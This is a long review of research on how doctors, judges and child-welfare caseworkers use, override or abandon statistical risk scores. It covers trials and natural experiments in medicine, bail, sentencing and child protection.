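In the early 1980s, American hospitals sent many people with chest pain to coronary care units unnecessarily. Researchers developed a formula that calculated the probability that a patient's heart was short of blood, using four facts from the patient's history and three from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, tested it at a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh. During a randomised trial that began in October 1984, only half of the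 worksheets included a table for working out the probability. Corey and Merenstein then dropped the consent form and the randomisation, left the worksheets in a dispenser, and counted how many the doctors took. Doctors made the calculation, which took 30 to 60 seconds, for 2 of 71 eligible patients (2.8%).

Doctors were free to ignore the score in both phases, although Sieck and Arkes say that use dropped when the formula stopped being mandatory. The staff enrolled only 58 of 462 eligible patients (12.6%) in the trial, and about half of those had a worksheet without the table, so doctors can have seen the score for only about 29 patients, or 6% of those eligible. With so few patients, the difference between 6% and 2.8% could easily be due to chance. Corey and Merenstein may be right that the visible presence of researchers encouraged use during the trial, but the case is better evidence that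 doctors never took up the score than that they gave it up.

After the study, the researchers interviewed the six doctors who had used the formula most. None thought it told them anything they didn't already know, and none wanted to keep using it. Only one considered the time it took a problem. More than one complained about particular facts the formula used. For example, a patient whose electrocardiogram showed a heart attack could get the same score as a patient with an old fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Doctors who had seen such an obvious error trusted the score less in later cases. Participants in Dietvorst's laboratory experiments reacted similarly to errors, but these doctors had a better reason, because the flaw they had found would recur in similar patients.

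The formula's benefits were also hard to notice. In an earlier trial at several hospitals, it had reduced unnecessary admissions by 30%, which Corey and Merenstein translate into a changed decision for one patient in 16. A doctor who tried it on ten patients would have about a 52% chance (15/16 to the tenth power) of seeing no changed decision. The Pittsburgh results were also mixed, so the doctors who saw little use in the score may have been judging it fairly. The share of false alarms among patients sent to the intermediate care unit fell from 71% to zero, but this involved only 16 patients, and there was no significant change across all monitored beds.

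People can also stop consulting a tool because they have learned what it teaches. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) describes a trial of the same formula at a 100-bed rural hospital. The researchers gave trainee doctors cards with charts of the probabilities and took them away on alternate weeks. The trial failed because the doctors' use of the coronary care unit had already improved after they heard the tool explained, before they began using it. The explanation may have taught them which signs to look for, although something else at the hospital could have changed at the same time. Counting how often doctors consulted the cards would have missed such an effect.

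### Bail in Kentucky and sentencing in Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring a risk assessment as part of the bail decision. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using records of more than one million criminal cases. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. The changes then eroded as judges went back to their previous habits, even though the law still required the assessment.

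*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) gives a more precise measurement, from Virginia's courts. In the early 2000s, the courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A score below a cutoff produced a recommendation for diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison, but judges could reject it. The paper compares defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups have almost the same risk, so a sudden difference between their sentences is probably an effect of the recommendation. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

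Stevenson and Doleac repeated the comparison for successive two-year periods. The difference at the cutoff was largest in the first period, fiscal years 2003 and 2004, and was already smaller in 2004 and 2005. Both periods include 2004, so the drop came from replacing the 2003 cases with the 2005 cases. In most later periods, the 95% confidence interval included zero. The effect may still have existed in those periods, because a small effect is hard to detect among the limited number of defendants close to the cutoff.

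They also tracked the share of low-risk defendants who received diversion, from a pilot programme in 1998 until 2017. It fell gradually from between 45% and 50% in the earlier years to between 35% and 40% in the later ones. This share measures how often judges' decisions agreed with the score, so it includes defendants whom judges would have diverted without any score. It could have fallen because judges became harsher in general or because the courts were seeing different crimes.

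Declining reliance explains both trends more simply than learning does. If judges had learned from the scores what raises the risk of reoffending and stopped needing the recommendation, like the doctors in the rural hospital, they would treat defendants on either side of the cutoff alike. But they would also go on diverting low-risk defendants at least as often as before, and Virginia's judges did so less often.

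Stevenson and Doleac suggest two reasons for the decline. The score may have attracted attention while it was new and training sessions reminded judges to use it, or judges may have tried it and not found it useful. A later survey found that only half of Virginia's judges always or almost always considered the score, and 38% relied mainly on their judicial experience. One judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." A single survey can't show whether these judges had once been more willing to use the score.

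The score's results gave judges little reason to keep using it. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac again found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. But an individual judge could hardly have known this, because detecting a fall in reoffending requires a statewide comparison over several years. Judges probably formed their opinion of the score from their own cases.

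Pennsylvania introduced a similar instrument for sentencing in 2020. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges there overwhelmingly ignore its recommendations, and distrust among individual judges doesn't explain this. If the judges never relied on the instrument, their behavior can't show whether reliance lasts. An agency in this position has to find out why people aren't using its model before it considers how long they would keep using it.

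### Before and after an election

Reliance can also rise and fall within a few months. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied American bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterward. The rate of misconduct among defendants awaiting trial changed little.

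An approaching election makes releasing a dangerous person riskier for the judge, and the effect ended when that pressure did. Nothing in this pattern suggests that the judges had learned anything about the algorithm or about themselves. Strictly speaking, they may not even have been relying on the algorithm. A judge who fears the voters has a reason to detain anyone who looks dangerous, and so would agree with more detention recommendations even without reading them. Reliance would be a more convincing explanation if, before elections, judges also more often followed recommendations to release low-risk defendants.

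### Forecasters who stay calibrated

Some professionals keep their confidence in line with their accuracy for years. The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain since the 1960s. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when its forecasters predicted a 30% chance of rain, it rained close to 30% of the time. Forecasters answer the same question every day, state the answer as a number and soon find out whether it rained, and few social workers or judges have any of these advantages.

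Weather forecasters also see predictions from computer models before they make their own, but comparing their forecasts with rainfall measures only their calibration, not how much they rely on the models. Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100. A forecaster who copies a perfectly calibrated model every day would be perfectly calibrated, and so would one who never looks at the model and always says 20%.

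The forecasters may be well calibrated partly because they copy the models' confidence, as apparently happened with people given AI advice in Cau and Spano's experiment. Forecasters also never stop getting feedback, so we can't tell from their record whether they would stay well calibrated without it.

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence on how long the effects of training last. Between 2011 and 2015, the American intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events, such as a leader losing office by a certain date. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that training of less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the four years, compared with an untrained group. The training taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened.

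In these tournaments, people applied what they had learned to new questions for months, far longer than the single session of the juror experiments. But they received scores as events were decided, which may have kept the lessons fresh. The improvement in Brier scores doesn't measure calibration alone, because scores also improve when people get better at telling which events will happen. The comparison concerned how well people forecast, not how they responded to a model's advice. Trained forecasters might accept a model's estimate more readily because they have learned to value statistics about similar events, or they might feel they need it less.

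### Overconfidence after years of results

Frequent feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence. Tournament chess players have a public Elo rating that rises and falls with their results. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025), Heck, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, players put their true ability 89 points above their rating.

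The Elo system converts a difference in rating, d, into an expected score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

At d = 89, the average player expected to score about 63% against opponents with the same rating, when the correct figure is 50%. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed to deserve, which suggests that few of them were underrated because they were improving quickly. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and the top players were well calibrated.

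A rating measures how well someone plays, not how well they expected to play, so the chess players had years of performance feedback but no calibration feedback of the kind used in the juror experiments. The competitive bridge players in *Unskilled and optimistic* received feedback closer to that kind. They predicted their result before each session and got accurate feedback on the prediction afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered past results without bias, but they kept predicting better results than they achieved.

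These players remembered their results correctly and were still overconfident, so forgetting can't fully explain why feedback fails. People can apparently know their record and still expect the next session to go better, much as students in the first juror experiment stayed confident about each new juror.

The result appears to contradict Keren's 1987 finding that expert bridge players are very well calibrated when predicting whether they will make their contracts. Keren's experts judged one hand at a time from specific cards, whereas the other players predicted their result for a whole session. A weather forecaster's task is more like Keren's, since a forecast of rain isn't a judgement of the forecaster's own talent. Calibration may last better when people estimate the chance of a particular event than when they rate themselves. If so, a caseworker may not learn from experience with cases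 how often she is right when she disagrees with a model, because that requires her to judge her own ability.

Neither study involved advice from a model. Most serious chess players know that computers play better than they do, so the players who overrated themselves against other people might still follow a computer's suggestions.

### Why reliance fades

The end of a mandate does not explain any of these declines well. The Pittsburgh doctors never had to use their formula. Kentucky kept its law while the changes faded, and Virginia judges kept receiving scores and were as free to reject them as before. A law can require judges to consider a score, but they can consider it briefly and then decide as they did before.

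Forgetting is more likely to be a problem for feedback than for the score itself. A judge who receives a recommendation in every case doesn't need to remember it, but may well forget what a training session taught about its accuracy. If forgetting caused the decline in Virginia, new training should have reversed it, at least for a while. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that early training sessions encouraged judges to use the score, which fits this explanation. But the training wasn't randomly assigned, and use would also have declined if judges had lost interest for other reasons.

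Habit could explain why Kentucky judges returned to their earlier practice, but they might also have done so because they tried the model and found it useless. An agency needs to know which happened. It can counter habit with reminders, or by making the recommendation take effect unless the official objects, but if the model is unhelpful, these measures would only increase overreliance. In the Pittsburgh interviews, the doctors who knew the formula best saw no value in it, which suggests disappointment. Kentucky's bail records don't show what judges thought of the assessment.

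Incentives are among the best-supported explanations. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations reducing the blame judges face if a released defendant commits a crime. Several judges in Virginia gave Stevenson and Doleac the same explanation. Virginia also had a score for sex offenders that could only be used to recommend longer sentences. Yet after the state adopted it, average sentences for rape fell by about 24%, perhaps because judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score.

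If people follow a model because it protects them from blame, they will probably rely on it for as long as the protection lasts, however accurate they think their own judgement is. Calibration feedback would do little to prolong this kind of reliance. The reliance might stop abruptly, for example after a newspaper blamed a judge for trusting a score.

Staff turnover could reduce an agency's average reliance on a statistical model even if calibration feedback has a lasting effect on the workers who receive it. Suppose a team follows the model in 60% of disagreements after feedback, while workers without feedback follow it in 40%. If a quarter of the staff leave each year and their replacements receive no feedback, about 42% of the staff will have had it after three years (0.75³). Average reliance will then have fallen from 60% to about 48% (0.42 × 60 + 0.58 × 40).

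The replacements may also become overconfident after a little experience. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes a 2018 study by Sanchez and Dunning in which complete beginners were not overconfident but became markedly so once they had some experience. Turnover is less likely to explain the decline in Virginia, where the effect of the recommendation had begun to shrink by the third year, too soon for many judges to have been replaced. In a child protection agency that loses many caseworkers every year, turnover could account for much of any decline. The agency could find out by following the same workers from year to year. If their reliance held steady while the average fell, the agency would need to give the feedback to new recruits rather than repeat it for everyone.

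## Agency records of when officials override risk scores

Courts and agencies that use risk scores usually record each score with the final decision, so researchers can count how often trained officials override a model in real cases. It is much harder to find out whether those overrides were right, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The same is true of the prisoners whom Pennsylvania's parole board refused to release.

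### Outcomes missing from the records

Evaluating an algorithm only on the defendants who were released gives a result that depends on whom the judges detained. Suppose 100 defendants have low scores, and 14 of them would offend if released. A judge detains 20 of the 100 for reasons of her own. If she chooses well and 10 of the 20 would have offended, only 4 of the other 80 do, and a policy of releasing everyone with a low score appears to fail 5% of the time instead of the true 14%. If she chooses badly and only 1 of the 20 would have offended, 13 of the other 80 do, and the same policy appears to fail 16% of the time.

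Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied the records of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They could not observe whether detained defendants would have offended if released, so they first assumed that none would have, and then that all would have. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. They got a much narrower estimate by using how the court assigns cases.

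### Comparing judges with the algorithm

The city's algorithm gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of arrest for a new crime. It recommends detaining defendants who score 6 for new crime and releasing everyone else, in many cases with regular check-ins. The researchers had 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. They overrode 18% overall, because the algorithm recommended detention in only about one case in six.

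A judge who overrides the algorithm may agree with it about who is riskiest and simply prefer to release more people, or fewer. Or she may disagree about who is riskiest. Only the disagreement about risk tests her skill at prediction, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases 85% of defendants competes against a rule that releases the 85% with the lowest scores:

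difference = misconduct rate among those the judge releases − misconduct rate if the algorithm released the same share

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. If the misconduct rate is 17% under the judge's decisions and 14% under the algorithm's, her departures from the algorithm's ranking have made her decisions less accurate.

The judge's own rate is in the records. The algorithm's rate isn't, because judges detained some of the people it would have released. To estimate it, the researchers relied on the court's shift system, which makes it close to random which judge hears the case of someone arrested at a given time and place. Each judge therefore sees much the same mix of defendants. The estimate has three steps:

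1. Take everyone with a score at or below some cutoff. For each judge, plot the share of these people she released against the share of those released who committed misconduct. Then draw a line through the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%. If judges who release 80% see 12% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 13%, the line reaches 14% at 100%. That is the rate with nobody detained, so no outcomes are missing from it.
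2. Repeat this for other cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%. Compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate.
3. Estimate the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm, allowing for the fact that a judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck.

The weak point is the extended line, because nobody can check that it stays straight. But it doesn't have to extend far, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

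They mainly estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though the standard error is 14 percentage points. These numbers come from the working paper by Angelova and colleagues, and the abstract of their published version in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same 90% and 10% split.

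It may seem impossible for a trained judge to do worse than chance, but the totals suggest how it happened. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the estimate for releasing everyone is only 14.7%. Judges released 83% of defendants, so the implied rate among the people they detained is

(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 ≈ 9%

On these figures, the judges detained people who were safer than average. The 9% estimate is very rough, because a one-point error in the 14.7% would move it by about six points.

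The objection that this measure misses some of the decision-maker's aims has less force here than it does for parole interviewers, who might not accept a technical breach as a test of their judgement. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who worries mainly about violence might still accept more missed hearings, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

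The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, so a judge in that group may have made many good exceptions along with even more bad ones. This fits Grove and Meehl's view that experts see too many "broken legs", or cases that seem to justify an exception to the statistical prediction.

### What set the better judges apart

Luck alone doesn't explain why some judges performed better than others. Among 54 judges with enough cases, a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for the city to reliably identify the best 10%.

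Angelova and colleagues therefore used a looser definition to compare better and worse judges. They called a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This group probably includes some judges who did no better than the algorithm, which would make the differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict which judges were high-skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill, but with 62 judges and this many traits, one such result could be due to chance.

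The high-skill and low-skill judges differed in their use of private information. Judges in this city generally decide from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. The report includes facts that the algorithm ignores, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and an officer's note that the defendant may threaten a witness. The researchers built a statistical model of each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The high-skill judges predicted misconduct better than the model of their own decisions did, and the low-skill judges predicted it worse than their model did. In the older research that Dawes and colleagues reviewed, the part of an expert's judgement that a weighted sum couldn't reproduce had no predictive value. In this city, that part made most judges' predictions worse but improved those of a minority.

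The low-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the aggravating factors that officers had noted. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as much more important than the high-skill judges did. The high-skill judges emphasized mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail more. They also tended to produce smaller racial gaps among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

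Low-skill judges were also more easily swayed by dramatic cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores, but the misconduct rate among the people they released did not detectably change. They apparently drew the wrong lesson from this feedback.

The researchers present these explanations as suggestive. If the explanations are right, a ban on overrides would improve the decisions of most judges and worsen those of a few. A cap on the number of overrides would not separate the two groups well, because both overrode at about the same rate.

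### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Release rates in the mid-Atlantic city dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Part of this drop could be a response to the higher risk and part to the recommendation itself. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the two using a change in Kentucky's bail policy.

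Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could see whether a defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high, but received no advice on how to use it. That month, the state began recommending against money bail for low and moderate risk defendants, without changing how it calculated risk. The lenient recommendation therefore applied to defendants just below the cutoff for high risk but not to those just above it. Albright compared how bail decisions changed on the two sides of the cutoff.

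Lenient decisions rose by around 40% in these marginal cases. Some of the rise may not be due to the recommendation, because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases, and on that basis she put the effect of the recommendation alone at 30% to 40%. These increases are relative, so if 50 out of 100 marginal defendants had been getting lenient bail, a 30% rise would bring the number to 65.

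She found that lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though a judge hardly needs a score to see that they are low-risk.

If judges had treated the algorithm only as information about risk, a recommendation based on a risk level they could already see should have changed nothing. A simplified version of Albright's model shows how protection from blame could have changed their decisions. A judge chooses lenient bail when

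probability of misconduct × cost to the judge of a bad outcome < cost of detention

Suppose a judge gives detention a weight of 10 and misconduct after lenient bail a weight of 50, where a higher weight is worse for her. She is then lenient whenever the probability of misconduct is below 20%. If she can say that she followed the state's recommendation, some of the blame for misconduct moves to whoever designed it. If this halves the weight of misconduct to 25, she is lenient up to a probability of 40%. A defendant with a 30% risk now gets lenient bail, even though her prediction about him hasn't changed.

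Bail records can't confirm this theory, because they don't contain judges' reasons. Judges can also learn from a recommendation what the state considers acceptable, and following it takes less effort than working out a decision. Either could have produced the same rise. Sentencing in Maryland offers some further support for her theory. Officials there sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges were more willing to follow a mistaken recommendation for a violent offender when it was too lenient than when it was too harsh. A lenient recommendation protects a judge who wants to be lenient, and judges need less protection when they are harsh.

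Fear of blame can't fully explain the overrides, however. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, which exposed them to the criticism they would be trying to avoid under this theory. But the algorithm there recommends detention for some people charged with minor offences, and judges may have expected little criticism for releasing them.

### How Allegheny's tool sets a default

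Child protection agencies have the same problem of missing outcomes, since they learn much less about families they don't visit. In Allegheny County, state law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse. Hotline staff decide whether the other reports, which mainly allege neglect, are investigated.

The county has changed the tool since its launch. Later versions predict only removal from the home, because another call to the hotline can have causes other than serious maltreatment. The tool now also makes an initial decision in some cases. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, in a summary of research from April 2024, described these rules:

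| Score | Children in the household | What the call worker sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | The label "high-risk protocol", without a number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or over | The label "low-risk protocol" | Screen out |
| Anything else | Any | The score | None |

Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county says they do so regularly. In an early study the county cites, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations. The investigators who later visit the family never see the score, so it can't influence what they conclude.

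The default matters because officials need to act only if they disagree with it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the tool reduced the gap of about 11 percentage points between investigation rates for Black and White children by 3.3 points. The effect was concentrated among high-risk referrals, where the default usually applies. This is consistent with the default changing decisions, although high scores might have had the same effect without a default.

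According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, before the tool was introduced, call workers did not learn how any of their cases turned out, whether or not they had recommended an investigation. They therefore had no calibration feedback and could not tell how often their confident judgements about a call were right.

### Workers who saw the wrong score

A software fault let researchers see how Allegheny's call workers responded to incorrect risk scores. After the launch, the system often entered a zero into the models for families that did have a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores. Most of the displayed scores were close to these, but some referrals wrongly received the mandatory label, which meant that call workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen them out, and others should have received it but didn't.

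Workers screened in 66% of all referrals with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that should not have had it. The difference was larger where the fault had made the score too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported these choices. More than half of the investigated referrals with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated referrals in that range.

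This is strong evidence that the workers did not follow the score blindly. It is weaker evidence that they noticed particular errors, because a worker who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern. She would have judged from the family's history in the county's records. The correct score was based on the same records, so her decisions would have matched it better than the faulty one.

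Workers didn't ignore the tool altogether. Among referrals whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share screened in rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. Yet within this group, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the mandatory-investigation label had caused the rise, workers should have screened in a smaller share of the referrals that wrongly lacked it. The tool's arrival may have led workers to read the records more carefully, but the data can't confirm this.

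The county had also left the original records open to its workers. If it had replaced them with a summary of the facts the model used, the same fault would have shown workers false zeros, and they would have had nothing to check them against.

### What caseworkers say when they see a score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, obtained transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Transcripts can show how officials reason their way to an override, which scores and decisions alone can't. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would leave home within two years. Teams with access to the score reviewed the family's history and the new report and formed a view before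 looking at it. Laboratory studies use the same sequence to measure how much people rely on a prediction.

When the score matched a team's judgement, the caseworkers treated it as confirmation and moved on. Scores in the middle of the range annoyed them. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were likely to enter care, which ran from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. These percentages might have made a 12 easier to interpret, but the teams discussed only the score.

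When the score disagreed with them, the caseworkers usually explained the difference away by arguing that the model relied too much on old records, gave too much weight to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, or lacked context. Some of these objections were sound. The model used nothing from the new report, and some of the families were already in contact with a social worker. Other objections were mistaken. For example, some caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, but the model did not use criminal records.

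Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of caseworkers questioning a score that agreed with them. This makes the teams' objections less convincing, because a model that leaves out the new report does so in every case, including those where its score matches the team's view.

Only two decisions changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a 20 led a team to contact the colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report on the child. Both changes were towards intervening. Only some of the teams could see a score, so two out of 207 is not the rate at which scores changed decisions.

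The researchers also found no detectable relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions, which they take to confirm that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. But people who ignore a useful model normally still agree with it more often than chance, as the students who had never heard of the juror equation did. The lack of any relationship suggests that the teams were judging something different from what the model predicted. They had to decide whether a particular allegation justified a visit, while the model predicted whether the child would enter care within two years. A caseworker can therefore reject a high score without believing she predicts better than the model.

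The teams knew researchers were recording them, and the county had only just introduced the tool, so they may have treated it differently later.

### A score that only morning teams could see

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar score in December 2021. Because of a limitation in the county's software, screening teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The data cover 2020 to 2023 and include about 130,000 observations, each of one child in one referral.

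The paper reports modest effects. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and moved some families from a formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment, but it did not increase investigations of high-risk referrals. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded.

These results need more caution than those of a natural experiment usually do. The paper describes comparing the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions, but it also reports that unreliable timestamps made this kind of comparison impossible. Without it, the effect of the score is hard to separate from other differences between the sessions. Morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, and the two handled somewhat different kinds of report. The direction of the overall effect also depends on the method. In the raw figures,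 teams that used the tool screened in more referrals than teams that didn't (46% compared with 39%), while the regressions show either fewer or no clear difference. Vaithianathan also works at the research centre that helped to develop Douglas County's tool, which is another reason to want an independent check.

Teams appeared to consult the tool more often over time, even as its effect on their decisions shrank. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that the teams had either learned what they could from the score or learned to disregard it, and that the model may also have become less accurate.

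The county's tool coloured its scores from green to red. The researchers compared referrals scoring just above and just below each colour change, as Stevenson and Doleac did with Virginia's cutoff. Most colour changes made no detectable difference, but referrals just inside the red range were more likely to be investigated than those just below it in orange. The county had deliberately not said what each colour meant for the decision, so some teams may have read red as a recommendation.

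These records don't establish that experienced staff follow scores less. Haim and Vaithianathan say less experienced screeners may rely more on the tool, but they could not test this. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that Allegheny's workers had learned to make decisions without a score, and ask whether people who joined after the launch would be as good at resisting a wrong one. Even if experienced staff override more, their overrides may be no better. Among the bail judges, years of experience did not predict who outperformed the algorithm.

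### Why officials may seldom override

Critics of some other systems have complained that officials hardly ever override them. These systems include VioGén, which Spanish police use to score the risk of further violence against women by their partners or former partners, and Poland's former system for sorting unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get.

Officials may rarely override a model because they have found that it is usually right, because they often reach the same conclusion on their own, or because overriding it takes too much work. Suppose an official disagrees with 20 of 100 recommendations, and each override requires a written reason and a supervisor's signature. If she overrides only the 4 she feels most strongly about, the agency will record an override rate of 4%. In interviews summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services,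 some call workers said they were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with the tool, and some felt pressure to follow it.

Fear of blame can also keep the override rate low, and it should make most overrides stricter than the model recommends. An official who is stricter takes little personal risk, while one who is more lenient will have to answer for any harm that follows. Before a bail judge in the mid-Atlantic city sees a case, a pretrial officer can recommend overriding the algorithm, with a supervisor's approval. Officers did this in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The judges, who needed no approval, made harsher overrides in about 10% of all cases and more lenient ones in about 9%. This difference is consistent with fear of blame among the officers, but it could also come from the agency's rules. Those rules allow officers to recommend an override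 only in specific situations, which may mostly be reasons to detain someone.

An agency could test these explanations by asking officials, in a random sample of cases, for their own decision before they see the model's recommendation. If their decisions already match the model's in nearly all of these cases, they have little reason to override it. If they often disagree at first but seldom override, the agency could drop the form and the signature for a randomly chosen half of its staff. A rise in overrides among that half would mean that the paperwork had been keeping the rate down.

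## Randomised trials of risk scores with working professionals

A randomised trial can show how far a score changes officials' decisions and whether the changes do any good, which agency records seldom show. Researchers randomly choose which cases come with a score, so the two groups start out similar, and a later difference between them is due to the score or to chance.

### A child protection trial in Colorado

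Grimon and Mills ran the most encouraging of these trials, which covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families the agency should investigate. The team could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of families, while the screen showed no score for the rest. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

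The score reflected the probability that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a 20. It used the family's welfare history but nothing from the new report. The team heard the whole report, then checked the score and talked until everyone agreed. Teams didn't have to follow the score or even open the tool, though they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions.

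To see how the children fared, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state. They counted six kinds of visit that doctors associate with maltreatment, put each count on a standard scale and averaged them into a "harm index". These are some of the results:

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (the baseline) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
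| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21%) | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol, per child | 0.079 | −0.034 (44%) | 0.063 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60%) | 0.004 |

The teams investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the score, so the children did better without more investigations. However, the 21% fall in injury admissions is uncertain, because its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

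The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them or the measure of the worst 1%. When they counted separate visits instead, the fall was 13% (p = 0.100). Other results support a real effect. All six kinds of visit became less common. A temporary fault hid the score from the team for 11% of the children in the group with the score, and those children fared about the same as the children without a score.

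The estimated effect is also surprisingly large, and the true effect may well be smaller. If the whole benefit came from better choices about which children to investigate, the investigations must have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per investigated child (0.05 / 0.3). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index only 0.46 higher than the rest. Teams probably made the same decision about many families with or without the score, so the benefit to children whose investigation depended on it would have to be larger still.

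The evidence on fairness is weaker. Teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. This gap nearly disappeared when teams had the score, but the sample included only 170 Black children. An earlier draft also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups, but a software error had produced that result, and the corrected result could be due to chance.

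In a concurrent trial of a similar tool at another agency, Fitzpatrick and others found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted that trial, which was too small to detect effects on children's health. Rhema Vaithianathan, whose research centre built the Colorado tool, also leads the research programme that includes the Colorado trial, so a replication by unconnected researchers would be valuable.

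### How a score can help people who don't follow it

Teams with the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Teams in both groups investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate. One possible reason is that the law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history. Another is that the agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

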